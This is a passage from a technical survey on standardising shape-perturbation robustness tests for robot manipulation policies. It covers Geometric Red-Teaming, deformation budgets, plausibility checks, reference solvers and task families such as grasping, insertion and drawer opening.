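Hand-picked points caused the larger fall in performance in two cases, and the model's points did in the other two. For grasping, Goel and colleagues also tried random candidate points, which caused a fall of 68.4%, and all the candidates together, which caused a fall of 71.4%. The model's choice is therefore a reasonable aid to finding failures. But the 37-point gap on the drawer task arose with the same policy and the same kind of search, so two laboratories that chose their own points could publish very different scores for one policy.

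A standard should therefore publish the handle and anchor points rather than let each laboratory choose them. Publishing only the prompt would not be enough, because the candidates start from a random sample and a newer model may give different output. The standard must also include the mesh file, because vertex 812 is in a different place on a mesh with different triangles. Releasing the deformed meshes too would be safest, since that would remove any differences due to $\lambda$ or the number of descent steps. These requirements follow from how the method works; Goel and colleagues do not propose them.

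### Scaling, and edits that protect the working parts

The simplest way to change an object's shape with a few numbers is to multiply its length, width and height each by its own factor. This needs only one mesh, and anyone can repeat it exactly. The factors also give the new position of every point on the object, which helps when a program has to transfer a grasp from the original. *Constraint-Preserving Data Generation for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2025) varies shape in this way to produce training data.

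Scaling a screwdriver to thicken its grip also thickens its blade. Scaling can also make a task impossible. A gear with a 10 mm hole fits a 9.8 mm shaft, but scaling the gear to 90% of its width shrinks the hole to 9 mm, which is too small for the shaft. At 120%, the gear is loose on the shaft.

Xiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation*, deal with this by marking the parts that matter for the task, such as the head of a wrench, and holding them fixed while the rest of the object changes. The user also marks movable points, as in Geometric Red-Teaming, but the program uses two other solvers. One stretches the object while preserving features such as cylindrical surfaces, and the other bends it while keeping each small patch as rigid as possible. Making 100 shapes takes about 15 seconds. The same displacements would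 give different surfaces under different solvers, so a protocol that describes shapes by their handle points has to name the solver.

Xiang and colleagues trained policies on shapes from their method, which protects certain parts, from scaling, and from a collection of similar meshes found online. All three groups of policies were almost perfect at picking objects up. At fastening screws, assembling parts and removing a gear, the policies trained with protected parts succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the others at most 65%. The comparison concerns training data, so it does not show which method makes the best tests. It does show that invalid shapes matter much more when two parts have to fit together than for a coarse grasp, where they make little difference.

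Their method also deforms the contact mesh to match the visible one. It ties each corner of the convex pieces used for contact to the nearest triangle on the original surface, so the corner moves with that triangle. Goel and colleagues instead recalculate the convex pieces for every shape in grasping and insertion. This could divide two nearly identical shapes into different pieces, which would change how they touch the gripper for a reason unrelated to the deformation.

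### Families of objects from a template

A procedural family is a set of objects that a program builds from a template with adjustable dimensions. *DoorGym* (Urakami, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2019) supplies 3,000 each of pull, lever and round doorknobs, and a script for making more in a commercial design program. It stores every knob as mesh files with a record of its data, so others can reuse the exact objects without that program.

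A policy trained on a single door succeeded in 92% of attempts on that door and 50% on varied doors. A policy trained on varied doors reached 95% on them. Both policies received the true position of the knob from the simulator. The doors also differed in physical properties, so the drop from 92% to 50% doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

The numbers in a template have a plain meaning, unlike handle displacements. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) varies the width of its door panels between 0.8 and 1.1 m, a range that anyone can check against real doors. The drawback is that every category needs its own hand-written template, and the family contains only the shapes that template allows. *UniDoorManip* (2024) argues that DoorGym's fixed templates give too little geometric variety and that policies therefore do badly on unseen doors. Its own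 dataset combines door bodies and handles from six categories, including cars, safes and refrigerators.

Goel and colleagues also list ManiSkill, a benchmark of manipulation skills, as a source of procedural variation. But for their drawer experiments, they took cabinets from PartNet-Mobility, a collection of ready-made jointed models. A tester can swap one of these cabinets for another but cannot adjust a dimension in steps, so the collection alone does not provide a severity scale.

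### Evolved objects

Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020), in *EGAD!*, used an evolutionary algorithm to fill a grid with 2,331 objects, arranged by shape complexity along one side and grasp difficulty along the other. A small neural network encodes each object by determining which cells of a 25-by-25-by-25 block are solid. The algorithm mutates and combines these networks, places each new object in the grid, and keeps up to four objects per square, preferring those that differ most from the rest.

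To measure complexity, the program adds up the triangle angles $\phi_i$ that meet at each vertex $j$ and subtracts the total from a full turn. It then calculates the entropy $H$ of the results, which is high when vertices take many different values:

$$\Phi_j=2\pi-\sum_i\phi_i,\qquad H=-\sum_b p(\Phi_b)\log p(\Phi_b),$$

where $p(\Phi_b)$ is the share of vertices in bin $b$ of a histogram.

Goel and colleagues use the same measure to quantify how much a deformed object differs from the original, but it can miss large changes. All eight corners of a plain box have the value $\pi/2$, so the entropy is zero, and it stays zero if the box becomes twice as wide. Dividing the faces into smaller triangles raises the entropy without changing the shape. The measure can describe how irregular a surface is, but a protocol cannot use it to measure the size of a deformation.

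For physical tests, Morrison and colleagues specify 49 objects that any laboratory can 3D-print. They scale each object so that its smallest dimension is at most 80% of the gripper's opening, or 60 mm for their 75 mm gripper. This makes results from different grippers fairer to compare, although the size of the printed objects then varies with the gripper. In 980 attempts with one grasping network, the success rate was 58% overall, 69% on the seven easiest objects and 40% on the seven hardest. The network did unexpectedly badly on some simple shapes, which led the researchers to find a fault in how it set the depth of its grasp.

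EGAD is the most reproducible set here, but it does not contain perturbations. Its objects are abstract forms with no nominal version, so there is no success rate on an unchanged object to compare with. They also have no function, so a robot cannot pour from them or plug them in.

### Models learned from a category

Newer methods learn how the members of a category differ. In *ShapeGen*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a network to map every point on one mug to the matching point on another, so that the inside of one handle corresponds to the inside of the other. They train it to preserve each point's distance from the surface, so a point 2 mm outside the first mug should land 2 mm outside the second. They train these maps from one template to every other shape in a library, which they extend by turning internet images into 3D models. Adding a shape takes about three minutes. To use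 the library with a real object, they scan the object, train one more map to the template, and spend about a minute marking the points that matter for the task.

This method can describe differences that scaling cannot, such as a differently curved handle, and those differences are hard for policies. After training on five demonstrations with one mug, a policy hung unfamiliar mugs on a rack in 1 of 20 attempts. With the generated demonstrations added to its training data, it succeeded in 9 of 20.

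Like any collection, a library gives testers a choice of mugs but no scale for measuring the differences between them. A different set of images or a retrained network would also produce different shapes, so the finished meshes would have to be public. The maps could still help with handle selection. A protocol could mark handle points on one template bowl and transfer them to every other bowl in the library. Testers would then not have to choose new points for each object, although nobody appears to have tested this.

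| Method | What it can express | What others need to repeat it | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling along axes | stretched or flattened copies | the mesh and three factors | one mesh |
| Handle and anchor points | smooth local changes, with the same parts | the mesh, the points, their displacements and the solver settings | one watertight mesh and a choice of points |
| Procedural family | any dimension built into the template | the generator and its settings, or the saved meshes | a template for each category |
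| Evolved set | abstract shapes of graded complexity | the published meshes and the scaling rule | a printer, for physical tests |
| Learned category model | varied shapes within a category | the finished meshes | images or models of many objects, a scan and some marking |

### Scans, damaged objects and soft ones

Geometric Red-Teaming requires a watertight, manifold mesh because the operators in equation 1 need one. A manifold surface never branches, as it would if three triangles shared one edge. Scans of real objects often have holes, noise or branching surfaces, so they need repair first. Two laboratories that repair the same scan separately will get different triangles, so a protocol should distribute the repaired mesh.

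Deformation can also damage a good mesh. Goel and colleagues found that large random displacements often made surfaces pass through themselves, and several of their CrashShapes had holes or thin walls that stopped the printing software from working. Dividing the shapes into convex pieces fixed this, but the printed object was then only an approximation of the deformed mesh, so the file sent to the printer should also be published.

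Moving a mesh's vertices can dent a mug but cannot snap off its handle, because the list of triangles is fixed. A test with broken objects therefore needs separate meshes.

Soft objects do not fit this scheme, since a T-shirt has a different shape each time it lands on the table. *FabricBench* (2026) varies only how crumpled a garment is at the start, keeping the garment and its appearance the same. On a task that involves flattening a T-shirt, success rates were 58 to 78 percentage points lower in the most crumpled setting than in the mildest, and fell to between 6% and 14%. *DeformGen* (2026) varies an object's shape by disturbing it locally in a physics simulator and letting it settle. Dragging points on the mesh would be a poor way to crumple a garment, because it could stretch the cloth in ways that real fabric does not allow.

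Softness can be tested separately from shape. *SoftVTBench* (2026) pairs soft objects with rigid twins of the same geometry, appearance and mass. When the objects varied, π0.5 scored 18.4 percentage points lower on the soft versions, while two other policies scored 2.6 and 2.0 points lower, differences too small to distinguish from noise. When the positions varied, one of those two scored 12 points higher on the soft objects. A protocol that includes soft objects would thus have to specify separately the shape at rest, the material and the state in which the rollout begins.

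## Which changes are plausible: constraints on the test cases

Moving four handle points on a screwdriver can thicken its grip. Moving the same points farther can push the metal shaft out through the side of the grip. A policy's failure on such an object is not evidence of how well it manipulates screwdrivers, so a protocol must specify which deformed objects count as test cases.

Goel and colleagues put the whole rule into one symbol. Their search looks for the deformation parameters $\theta$ that give policy $\pi$ its lowest score $\mathcal{J}$ on the deformed mesh $D_\theta(M)$:

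$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta,\;D_\theta(M)\in\mathcal{G}(M)}\mathcal{J}(\pi,D_\theta(M)).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(M)$ is the set of physically plausible deformations of the nominal mesh $M$. The method has no explicit test for whether a mesh belongs to this set. To keep shapes plausible, it relies on the deformation solver, the anchor points, and an optional limit on how far the handle points move.

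### Five conditions

A standard needs tests that another laboratory can repeat, and "plausible" covers at least five conditions, each needing its own test. The admissible set for an object and a task contains every perturbation that passes all five tests and is no larger than a stated limit. The division into five conditions is an inference, although Goel and colleagues and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* state parts of it. The table applies the conditions to a robot that has to lift a closed jar with a gripper that opens to 8 cm.

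| Condition | Test | A jar that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound geometry | A program checks that the mesh is closed, that its surfaces do not cross and that its walls have a minimum thickness. | An ordinary jar whose mesh lacks one triangle in the base |
| Physical possibility | The simulation runs for a few seconds without the robot, and nothing overlaps, jumps or falls over. | A jar that starts 5 mm inside the tabletop |
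| Same kind of object | People who have not read the instruction name the object. | A jar so flat that people call it a tin |
| Unchanged goal | The success check returns "no" for the start state and "yes" for a finished state that the tester sets up. | A jar so tall that its centre starts above the height that counts as lifted |
| Achievable task | A reference solver completes the task with the same arm, gripper and time limit. | A straight-sided jar 9 cm across and 12 cm tall |

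The 9 cm jar is the easiest to overlook. Shops sell jars like it, so it would pass a realism check, and every policy would then score 0% on it. The flat jar is a fair task for the robot, but the result should be reported in a test of tins.

The geometry check has to run on the deformed mesh before the simulator divides it into convex pieces. In the plug experiments, that division repaired holes and thin walls, so a check run afterward could pass a mesh that the deformation had damaged.

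The changed object's weight must also be physically possible. A bottle that becomes 20% wider in both horizontal directions has 44% more volume. If the simulator keeps the density fixed, the shape test also makes the bottle 44% heavier. If it keeps the mass fixed, the material becomes less dense. Either choice is defensible for a small change, but two laboratories that choose differently are running different tests.

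For soft objects, satisfying one physical condition can break another. *DeformGen* gives the example of a rope draped over a fixture, where moving the rope out of the fixture may stretch it or pull it off its support. *DeformGen* argues that larger direct changes to geometry give more variety but also more implausible states, and that a later repair step can satisfy such linked conditions only approximately. Its own method avoids the repair step because the simulator handles collisions and material behaviour throughout. This works for rope and cloth, but simulated forces don't change the shape of a rigid object such as a screwdriver, so changes to rigid shapes still need separate checks.

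*LIBERO-Pro2.0* sets specific written conditions for plausible changes. When it changes an opening, the contact geometry must leave room for the whole object, with positive clearance and enough depth. When it blocks a path, the arm must still be able to reach its target and have a complete collision-free route. A replacement object must belong to the same class and remain graspable. A standard protocol would also have to specify how a tester checks each condition.

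### The deformation budget

None of the five tests limits how much a shape may differ from the nominal one. A jar can widen from 6 cm to 7.9 cm and pass all five, so two laboratories could follow the same rules and still run robustness tests of very different severity.

Goel and colleagues set a limit with a deformation budget. If the object has $m$ handle points and $d_i$ is the displacement of point $i$, they calculate the average distance moved:

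$$\mathrm{SS}(D)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The tester chooses a budget $\tau$ in metres. A candidate is within it if $\mathrm{SS}(D)\le\tau$. If a candidate goes over, the program multiplies every displacement by the same factor:

$$P_\tau(D)=s\,D,\qquad s=\min\left\{1,\frac{\tau}{\mathrm{SS}(D)}\right\}.$$

Suppose three handle points move by 2, 4 and 6 mm. The average displacement is 4 mm, so a budget of 3 mm makes $s$ 0.75 and the new displacements 1.5, 3 and 4.5 mm. Each point still moves in its original direction and the displacements keep their proportions, so a bulge becomes shallower but stays in the same place. The program rescales before it deforms the mesh, so it spends no simulation time on shapes that exceed the budget.

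An average is a weak limit, however. With ten handle points and a 3 mm budget, one point may move 30 mm if the other nine stay still, which would dent a 7 cm wide bottle nearly halfway through. The maximum movement of a single point grows with the number of points, from 6 mm with two points to 12 mm with four under the same budget. A tester could therefore permit a larger dent by adding handle points that never move. A search for failures will tend to find such shapes, because concentrating the movement on the part that the gripper touches can impair the policy more than spreading it out.

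The name "Smoothness Score" (SS) is misleading because two neighbouring points that move 3 mm in opposite directions score the same as two that move 3 mm together, even though the opposite moves create a ridge.

The simplest repair is to limit the largest displacement instead of the average. A 3 mm maximum would scale the displacements of 2, 4 and 6 mm to 1, 2 and 3 mm. But this still measures only the handle points, and the surface between or beyond them can move further. Pushing a point near the anchored end of a long tool may swing the far end like a lever. A protocol could measure the finished mesh instead and require

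$$\max_j\lVert v'_j-v_j\rVert\le\tau,$$

where $v_j$ and $v'_j$ are the positions of vertex $j$ before and after the deformation. This is easy to compute, since the method keeps the same vertices. It also covers the whole surface, because no point inside a triangle moves further than the corner that moves most. To exclude ridges, the protocol would need a second limit on how much any triangle may stretch or shrink, which its Jacobian shows. Both limits are proposals inferred from the weaknesses of the average.

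A fixed limit in millimetres also allows a proportionally larger change on a small object than on a large one. Goel and colleagues offer a size-normalised budget, $\hat\tau=\tau/B_{\max}$, where $B_{\max}$ is the longest side of the box around the object. A value of 0.015 allows 3 mm on a 20 cm screwdriver and 0.75 mm on a 5 cm plug. This suits objects with similar proportions. It allows too much change on long, thin ones, since a 30 cm spatula gets 4.5 mm even if its handle is only 20 mm wide. It also doesn't account for how closely parts have to fit. The plug's 0.75 mm could be harmless on its plastic grip but far too much on the metal connector.

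For manufactured parts, the engineering drawing provides a better limit. If it specifies a connector width of 12 mm plus or minus 0.05 mm, the test can cover exactly the widths that the factory would accept. A failure inside that range matters because the robot will eventually meet such a part. Tolerances don't help with broad categories such as bottles or mugs, which come from many designs. For these, a tester can measure a sample of real objects, as suggested above for severity levels, but setting a separate range for each dimension is not enough. A screwdriver with the greatest length and the thinnest grip in the sample is within both ranges but may be unlike any screwdriver on sale. The limit should therefore apply to combinations of dimensions, for example by requiring each test shape to be close to at least one measured object.

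### What the budget does to the results

Goel and colleagues ran their search with and without the average budget, choosing handle points the same way in both runs. The table gives the average drop in performance on the worst shape found, relative to the nominal object, and the change in shape complexity, which measures how irregular the surface is.

| Task and policy | Drop without budget | Drop with budget | Change in complexity, without and with budget |
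|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, points chosen by the language model | 76.3% | 58.3% | 0.041; 0.002 |
| Opening a drawer, points chosen by hand | 98.9% | 44.7% | 0.054; 0.021 |
| Inserting a plug, policy given positions, points chosen by hand | 73.95% | 60.9% | 0.096; 0.032 |
| Inserting a plug, policy given a 3D scan, points chosen by hand | 71.7% | 43.4% | 0.155; 0.044 |

The drawer figures measure how far the drawer opened, while the other rows give success rates. With the budgeted shapes, the drawer still opened a little more than half as far as usual.

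Goel and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on large deformations. The results for grasping and for the insertion policy that receives positions support this, since performance still falls by more than half from its nominal level. The other two rows support it less strongly. Their average drops are below 50%, the threshold for a CrashShape, so the search no longer found a catastrophic failure in the typical case. For drawers, more than half of the original effect came from shapes that the budget excludes.

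The results table does not list the limit $\tau$, so the figures cannot be used to rank the tasks by fragility. A change of a few millimetres is small for a cabinet but large for a plug. The shapes are the worst that a search of ten rounds with ten candidates each could find, and worse ones may exist within the limit. A standard should require every such result to be reported with the object's dimensions, $\tau$ and the size of the search.

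### Shape complexity as a warning sign

The complexity column uses the entropy of the vertices' angle values, which rises as those values spread over more bins of a histogram. Morrison and colleagues used the same measure to arrange their evolved objects. For each object, Goel and colleagues take the ten shapes on which the policy did worst and report the median increase over the nominal mesh.

When the language model chose the handle points for the drawer task, the median increase was 1.517. With hand-picked points on the same task it was 0.054, and the largest value in any other setting was 0.358. A histogram with $k$ equally full bins has an entropy of $\log k$. If the logarithm is natural, an increase of 1.517 is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of equally full bins by about 4.6, and an increase of 0.054 to multiplying it by less than 1.06.

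A crumpled or self-intersecting surface would produce such a jump, but so might a gentle bend in a cabinet panel. Cabinets consist mostly of flat panels, where almost every vertex has the value zero, so bending one can spread the values over new bins. The median rules out a single bad shape among the ten, but one unusual cabinet could still raise the average for the whole set.

Someone therefore has to inspect the meshes before using the result, especially on this task. The drawer experiments used the deformed triangle meshes directly for contact, without dividing them into convex pieces, so any crumpling would have affected the contact physics. The shapes also reduced the policy's performance less than those made with hand-picked points. A policy can thus fail without a large increase in complexity, and such an increase is not a good sign that it will fail.

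Goel and colleagues defend the measure as a guide to plausibility because earlier work found that it matches people's sense of how complex a shape is. But real objects can be complex, and a screwdriver 2 mm thick and 1 m long is simple but implausible. Complexity also doesn't determine how hard an object is to grasp, since the objects of Morrison and colleagues fill 93% of their grid of complexity and grasp difficulty. A protocol could sensibly use the measure to flag shapes for inspection, setting a threshold for each type of mesh and requiring a person to check any shape above it.

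### Using an image model to judge plausibility

Inspecting thousands of shapes by hand is slow, so a protocol might use a network to assess them instead. *As-Plausible-As-Possible* uses one in the second stage of its mesh editor. It renders the deformed mesh and gives a noisy version of the image to an image-generating network. The network was trained to remove noise from ordinary pictures, so its correction indicates how the rendering would have to change to look more like them. The program passes that correction back to the triangles' Jacobians to adjust the shape. It also fine-tunes the network so that the edited object keeps its identity.

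Goel and colleagues compared shapes made with and without this stage. The two versions looked almost the same for 15 objects from the original method's collection, but for a USB plug, the learned prior produced grossly unrealistic shapes. The table gives the Chamfer distance from the nominal plug, multiplied by 1,000.

| Part of the plug | With the image prior | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plug | 5.074 | 0.793 |
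| Connector head | 11.833 | 0.186 |

The anchor points were meant to hold the head in place, but the head moved about 64 times as far from its original shape with the image prior as without it. Goel and colleagues suggest this happened because USB plugs are rare in the network's training images and because the prior favored a smoother overall shape over local accuracy.

This result shows that a network trained on pictures can distort the dimension a task depends on, but one object is not enough to show that learned priors fail on industrial parts in general. The prior is also slow. One deformation takes 10 minutes with it and 22 seconds without it, so deforming 100 candidates in a search would take nearly 17 hours instead of about 37 minutes.

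The language model that chooses handle points cannot test whether an object is still the same kind of thing, because it ranks groups of points before the search has produced any shapes. Moving the same group of points on a bowl's rim can give a wider bowl or a buckled one, depending on the displacements, so the judge has to see the finished shape.

### What human reviewers can and cannot check

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* had researchers review all 1,648 perturbed cases in six rounds. In each round they ran every case twice with π0.5 and watched the videos, for a total of 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of video, or about 15 seconds per rollout. They checked that the intended change had occurred, that the instruction still made sense, and that the task was still physically possible. They corrected and reran faulty or ambiguous cases, and removed combinations they could not make valid. Because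 changes in timing are hard to see, they also checked the execution logs for those cases.

Review on this scale is good at catching visible mistakes, such as a bowl that floats, an obstacle that misses the path or a plate that moves at the wrong moment. It is less suited to an object-centric test with small changes. Half a millimetre of clearance around a plug is almost invisible in a video of a whole tabletop, and a heavier bottle looks the same as a lighter one until the robot lifts it.

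The reviewers also knew what each change was supposed to be, and someone who knows that an object is a stretched mug will probably see a mug. Independent people who name the object without seeing the instruction would give better evidence. The account of the review omits how many cases the reviewers rejected and how often they agreed, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the review was.

Every video shows π0.5 attempting the task. A success proves that the case is solvable, but after a failure reviewers have to judge from the scene whether another policy could have succeeded. Repeatedly correcting cases after watching only π0.5 might also make them slightly better suited to that policy, though the results don't establish this.

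### The reference solver

A reference solver is a person, a planner or a specially trained policy that attempts each perturbed task to show that it can still be done. One success is enough, provided the solver used the same arm, gripper, starting state, time limit and success check as the policies under test. Failure doesn't show that the task is impossible, even if many policies fail, because they may share a weakness.

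One of the runtime shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* places a blocking object near the receiver just before the robot puts down what it is carrying. In the Object suite, 16 of the 17 policies scored 0% under this shift, while LingBot-VA scored 100%. If the researchers had tested only the other 16, the blocked task would have seemed impossible.

Some training methods assume that an environment is unsolvable if the agent has never solved it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses this as an approximation, because determining whether a complex environment has a solution is often computationally infeasible, and gives such environments a score of zero. This is reasonable in training, where the aim is to spend time on tasks an agent can learn from. In a robustness test, the same rule would remove the cases that expose a weakness common to all current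 policies.

A protocol should accept a solution from any of several solvers, because even a strong policy can fail where others succeed. LingBot-VA had the highest nominal success rate of the 17 policies, at 98.5%, but when *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changed the clearance and pose of an opening, it scored 0% in three of the four suites. The other 16 policies all had some success in each of those three.

A search for failure needs the solver most, because an impossible object gives the lowest score there is. Researchers who generate training environments met this problem earlier. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) added a second learning agent to the process. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies the idea to websites, explains the reason. If the program that designs environments earns its reward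 only from the first agent's failures, impossible environments pay best. The method instead rewards it for regret, the gap between what the second agent can achieve and what the first one does:

$$\text{regret}=\max_i R^{A}_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R^{P}_i,$$

where $R^A_i$ and $R^P_i$ are the results of the second and the first agent in attempt $i$. Take a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A plug that nobody can insert has a regret of zero. A plug that the second agent can insert, and the tested policy inserts in 10% of attempts, has a regret of 0.9. Geometric Red-Teaming could use the same quantity in place of the success rate alone, with the reference solver as the second agent, though this is an inference and Goel and colleagues do not do it. The weakness is that a poor solver hides hard but solvable shapes, because they too have a regret of zero.

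Goel and colleagues trained the insertion policies further on selected CrashShapes, and the policies then succeeded on them in more than 80% of simulated attempts, which shows that those plugs were solvable. They did no such training for grasping or drawers, so the largest drop they report, 98.9% for drawers, comes from shapes that no policy is known to have mastered. The deformed handles may be difficult, or some of them may leave the gripper nothing to pull.

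Using a motion planner, which calculates a collision-free movement from known geometry, takes less effort than training a policy for every shape. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) used one to record 200 demonstrations for each of 80 household tasks, half of them among obstacles placed where the arm would normally move. These demonstrations show that the recorded scenes are solvable. But when the benchmark replaces the target with an unfamiliar object, the old grasp may no longer work, so the new scene needs its own solution. π0.5 lost less than one percentage point with the unfamiliar targets, so most of them must have been manageable, although the average doesn't show whether any particular one was.

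Some benchmarks check only whether the arm can reach. *One Hand Watches The Other* (2026) describes how RLBench, a simulated benchmark with more than 100 tasks, places objects across a wide area, tests whether the arm can reach the necessary poses, and samples a new placement if it cannot. The paper extends this to moving objects by checking two fixed arrangements and moving the objects between them. Points between two reachable arrangements may still be unreachable, for example if the path passes behind an obstacle. The 9 cm jar would also pass a reach test, because the arm can get to it even though the gripper is not wide enough to grasp it. Resampling also silently removes cases near the limit of what the robot can do, so a protocol should record how many cases it rejected and why.

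For difficult contact, the best solver may be a person controlling the robot remotely. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* collected 30 demonstrations for each of its 1,313 training cases, from people, π0.5 and a general-purpose AI model that wrote code. It has no such set for the 335 evaluation cases that determine the scores. One successful demonstration for each of these would add only 335 recordings to the 39,390 already collected.

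The protocol must also record what information the solver receives. A planner may have access to properties, such as a bottle's weight, that a policy with one camera cannot observe, so the planner's success proves only that the robot can physically do the task. In the drawer experiments of Goel and colleagues, the policy received the position of the handle but not its shape, so it could not have adapted to a new handle before touching it. Even if a planner opened the same drawer, the policy's failure would still be partly due to the missing shape information.

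In a simulator, a robot's finger may pass through a thin wall and produce a success that no real robot could repeat. Testers should therefore replay the solution, inspect the contacts and test it from several starting positions.

Each case then gets one of three labels: solved if a solver has completed it, impossible if a measurement or calculation proves that it cannot be done, and unresolved otherwise. Solved cases count towards the score, and impossible ones are removed from the test. Unresolved cases should be published in a list with their meshes and settings so that other laboratories can attempt them. If someone solves one, it can join the next version of the test, and existing scores remain valid because the case never counted towards them.

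## Which tasks and objects the test must cover

The same deformed object can be a fair test in one task and an impossible one in another, so a claim that a policy is "robust to shape" has little meaning unless it specifies the task.

Tasks differ in how much change in object size they tolerate. A gripper that opens to 80 mm has 20 mm to spare around a bottle 60 mm wide, and making the bottle 1% wider uses up 0.6 mm, or 3%, of that space. A 9.8 mm peg has only 0.2 mm to spare in a 10 mm hole, and making the peg 1% wider uses up about 0.1 mm, or half, of it.

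A protocol has to group its tasks into families, so that all the tasks in a family share a skill and a success test. Each family has its own critical geometry, meaning the part of the object whose dimensions determine whether an attempt succeeds. Goel and colleagues tested three families: grasping, insertion and opening drawers.

### Grasping

For a gripper with two flat fingers, the critical geometry is the pair of patches where the fingers land. The patches have to be closer together than the gripper opens, and they must not slope too steeply. If $\alpha$ is the angle between a patch and the fingertip, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, the finger slides off unless

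$$\tan\alpha\le\mu,$$

even before the object's weight comes into play. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 the patch may slope by about 27 degrees, and with 0.2 by only about 11. The same dent is thus a harder test on a slippery bottle than on a rubbery one, so a protocol has to fix the friction even when it varies only the shape. It also has to fix the mass and where the mass sits, because a tool gripped far from its centre of mass tends to rotate.

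Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful grasp. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) requires a lift of more than 10 cm. *A Cross-Embodiment Gripper Benchmark for Rigid-Object Manipulation in Aerial and Industrial Robotics* (2025) requires a lift of 5 cm within three seconds, then three seconds without slipping. Goel and colleagues lift the object, move it 10 cm sideways and back, and count any slip as a failure. A bottle that slowly slides out of the grip could pass the first test and fail the other two. The sideways motion is best for testing different object shapes, because a poor contact may survive a gentle lift. But the force on the object depends on how fast the arm accelerates, which Goel and colleagues do not report and a standard would have to specify.

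### Insertion

For insertion tasks, the critical geometry is the clearance between the two parts, the shape of their leading edges and the depth of the hole. Depth matters because a peg with clearance $c$ inserted to depth $h$ can tilt by only roughly $c/h$ radians, so 0.2 mm of clearance at a depth of 20 mm allows a little over half a degree. Friction and the stiffness of the parts determine whether a slightly tilted peg slides in or jams. The grip also matters because a plug can turn between the fingers when it touches the socket.

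Goel and colleagues count an insertion as successful if the plug ends up less than 3 mm above the socket's base and the average distance between four pairs of marked points on the plug and socket is less than 0.15 m. The 0.15 m threshold is probably a misprint, because it is longer than most USB plugs and a plug lying on the table beside the socket could meet both conditions.

Insertion also involves a second object, the socket. Widening only the plug changes the clearance, while widening the plug and socket together changes their size but keeps the clearance. A protocol should list these as separate tests.

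### Doors and drawers

An articulated object has parts that move on a joint. Its critical geometry includes the thickness of the handle, the gap behind it and, on a door, the handle's distance from the hinge. Opening a door that needs a torque $M$ takes a pull of $M/r$ at distance $r$ from the hinge, so moving the handle from 60 cm to 30 cm doubles the pull. It also makes the hand follow a tighter curve. The tolerance is between those of the other two families, because the fingers have to fit behind the handle but do not have to match it. Mass, joint friction, stiffness and end stops also affect the result.

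A test can measure success as a distance or judge it against a pass mark. Goel and colleagues record how far the drawer opens, up to 39 cm, while *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors* counts a success once a hinged object has turned by more than 30 degrees. The choice can decide the result. If a changed handle makes every attempt stop at 20 cm, the drawer opens to 51% of its range. The same attempts would score 100% success with a pass mark of 15 cm and 0% with a pass mark of 25 cm.

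### What the three families leave out

In pouring, the critical geometry is the container's lip and interior, and the result is measured by how much is transferred and how much is spilled. A tester who widens a cup must also decide whether to keep the volume of water or its level the same. Tool use has two critical regions, the grip and the working end, and the tool's length determines how far an angular error at the grip moves the working end. A one-degree error moves the tip of a 20 cm screwdriver by 3.5 mm and the tip of a 30 cm one by 5.2 mm. A task with cloth needs its own measure of success, such as the area that lies flat.

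Two-handed tasks also test coordination between the hands. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, a two-armed robot fits a chain around two sprockets. The robot scores 0.5 points for one sprocket, 0.7 for two, 0.9 once the chain also lines up with its tensioner, and 1 when it lets go. Partial scores suit such a long task, but these trials did not test robustness because they used only variations like those in the training data.

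A test could vary the force a task requires as a separate perturbation. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a set of everyday tasks with printable parts, uses printed springs to set this force without changing how the parts fit or look, so a tester could make a button stiffer while keeping its shape.

A first standard could reasonably start with grasping, insertion and articulated objects, for which object-centric experiments already exist. It should label its scores with the names of these task families, because a policy that works on unusual handles may still spill water from an unusual cup.

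### How recent suites divide their tasks

General benchmarks mostly group tasks by the ability they test. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) has 42 simulated tasks and 18 on physical robots that other teams can operate remotely. The simulated tasks cover five dimensions: generalisation (12 tasks), precision (8), long sequences (8), memory (6) and "open" tasks (8), whose specific goals do not appear in the training data. The overall score weights the five dimensions equally, which keeps the largest group from dominating but makes each memory task count twice as much as a generalisation task.

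Half of the generalisation episodes change the target object along with the lighting, clutter and background, so the combined result can't show how much of a drop in performance came from the object. These episodes make up a tenth of the overall score.

The precision dimension, which includes tasks such as pushing tubes into narrow holes, comes closest to a task family defined by geometry. Such tasks need their own score, as *RoboDojo*'s physical tests show. On one robot, π0.5 stacked bowls in 6 of 10 attempts and plugged in a charger in none, so an average of 30% would misrepresent its performance on both tasks. The other nine policies never plugged in the charger either, although human operators always did.

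Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, offer 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks with labels for three competencies. Visual tasks (91) depend on colour, size or the kind of object, relational ones (44) on counting, conjunctions or spatial relations, and procedural ones (36) on stacking, turning objects over or using them appropriately. A task can have several labels. Its difficulty is the number of subtasks plus a weight from 0 for visual identification to 3 for turning objects over or dynamic tasks. Totals up to 2 are simple, 3 and 4 are moderate, and anything higher is complex. (The paper counts 65, 38 and 18 tasks at these levels, which adds up to 121.)

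This formula doesn't include tolerance, so placing a block in a wide bin would get the same rating as placing it in a tight slot if the steps and skills were the same. The levels don't predict success well either. π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts at simple tasks, 31.5% at moderate ones and 13.5% at complex ones.

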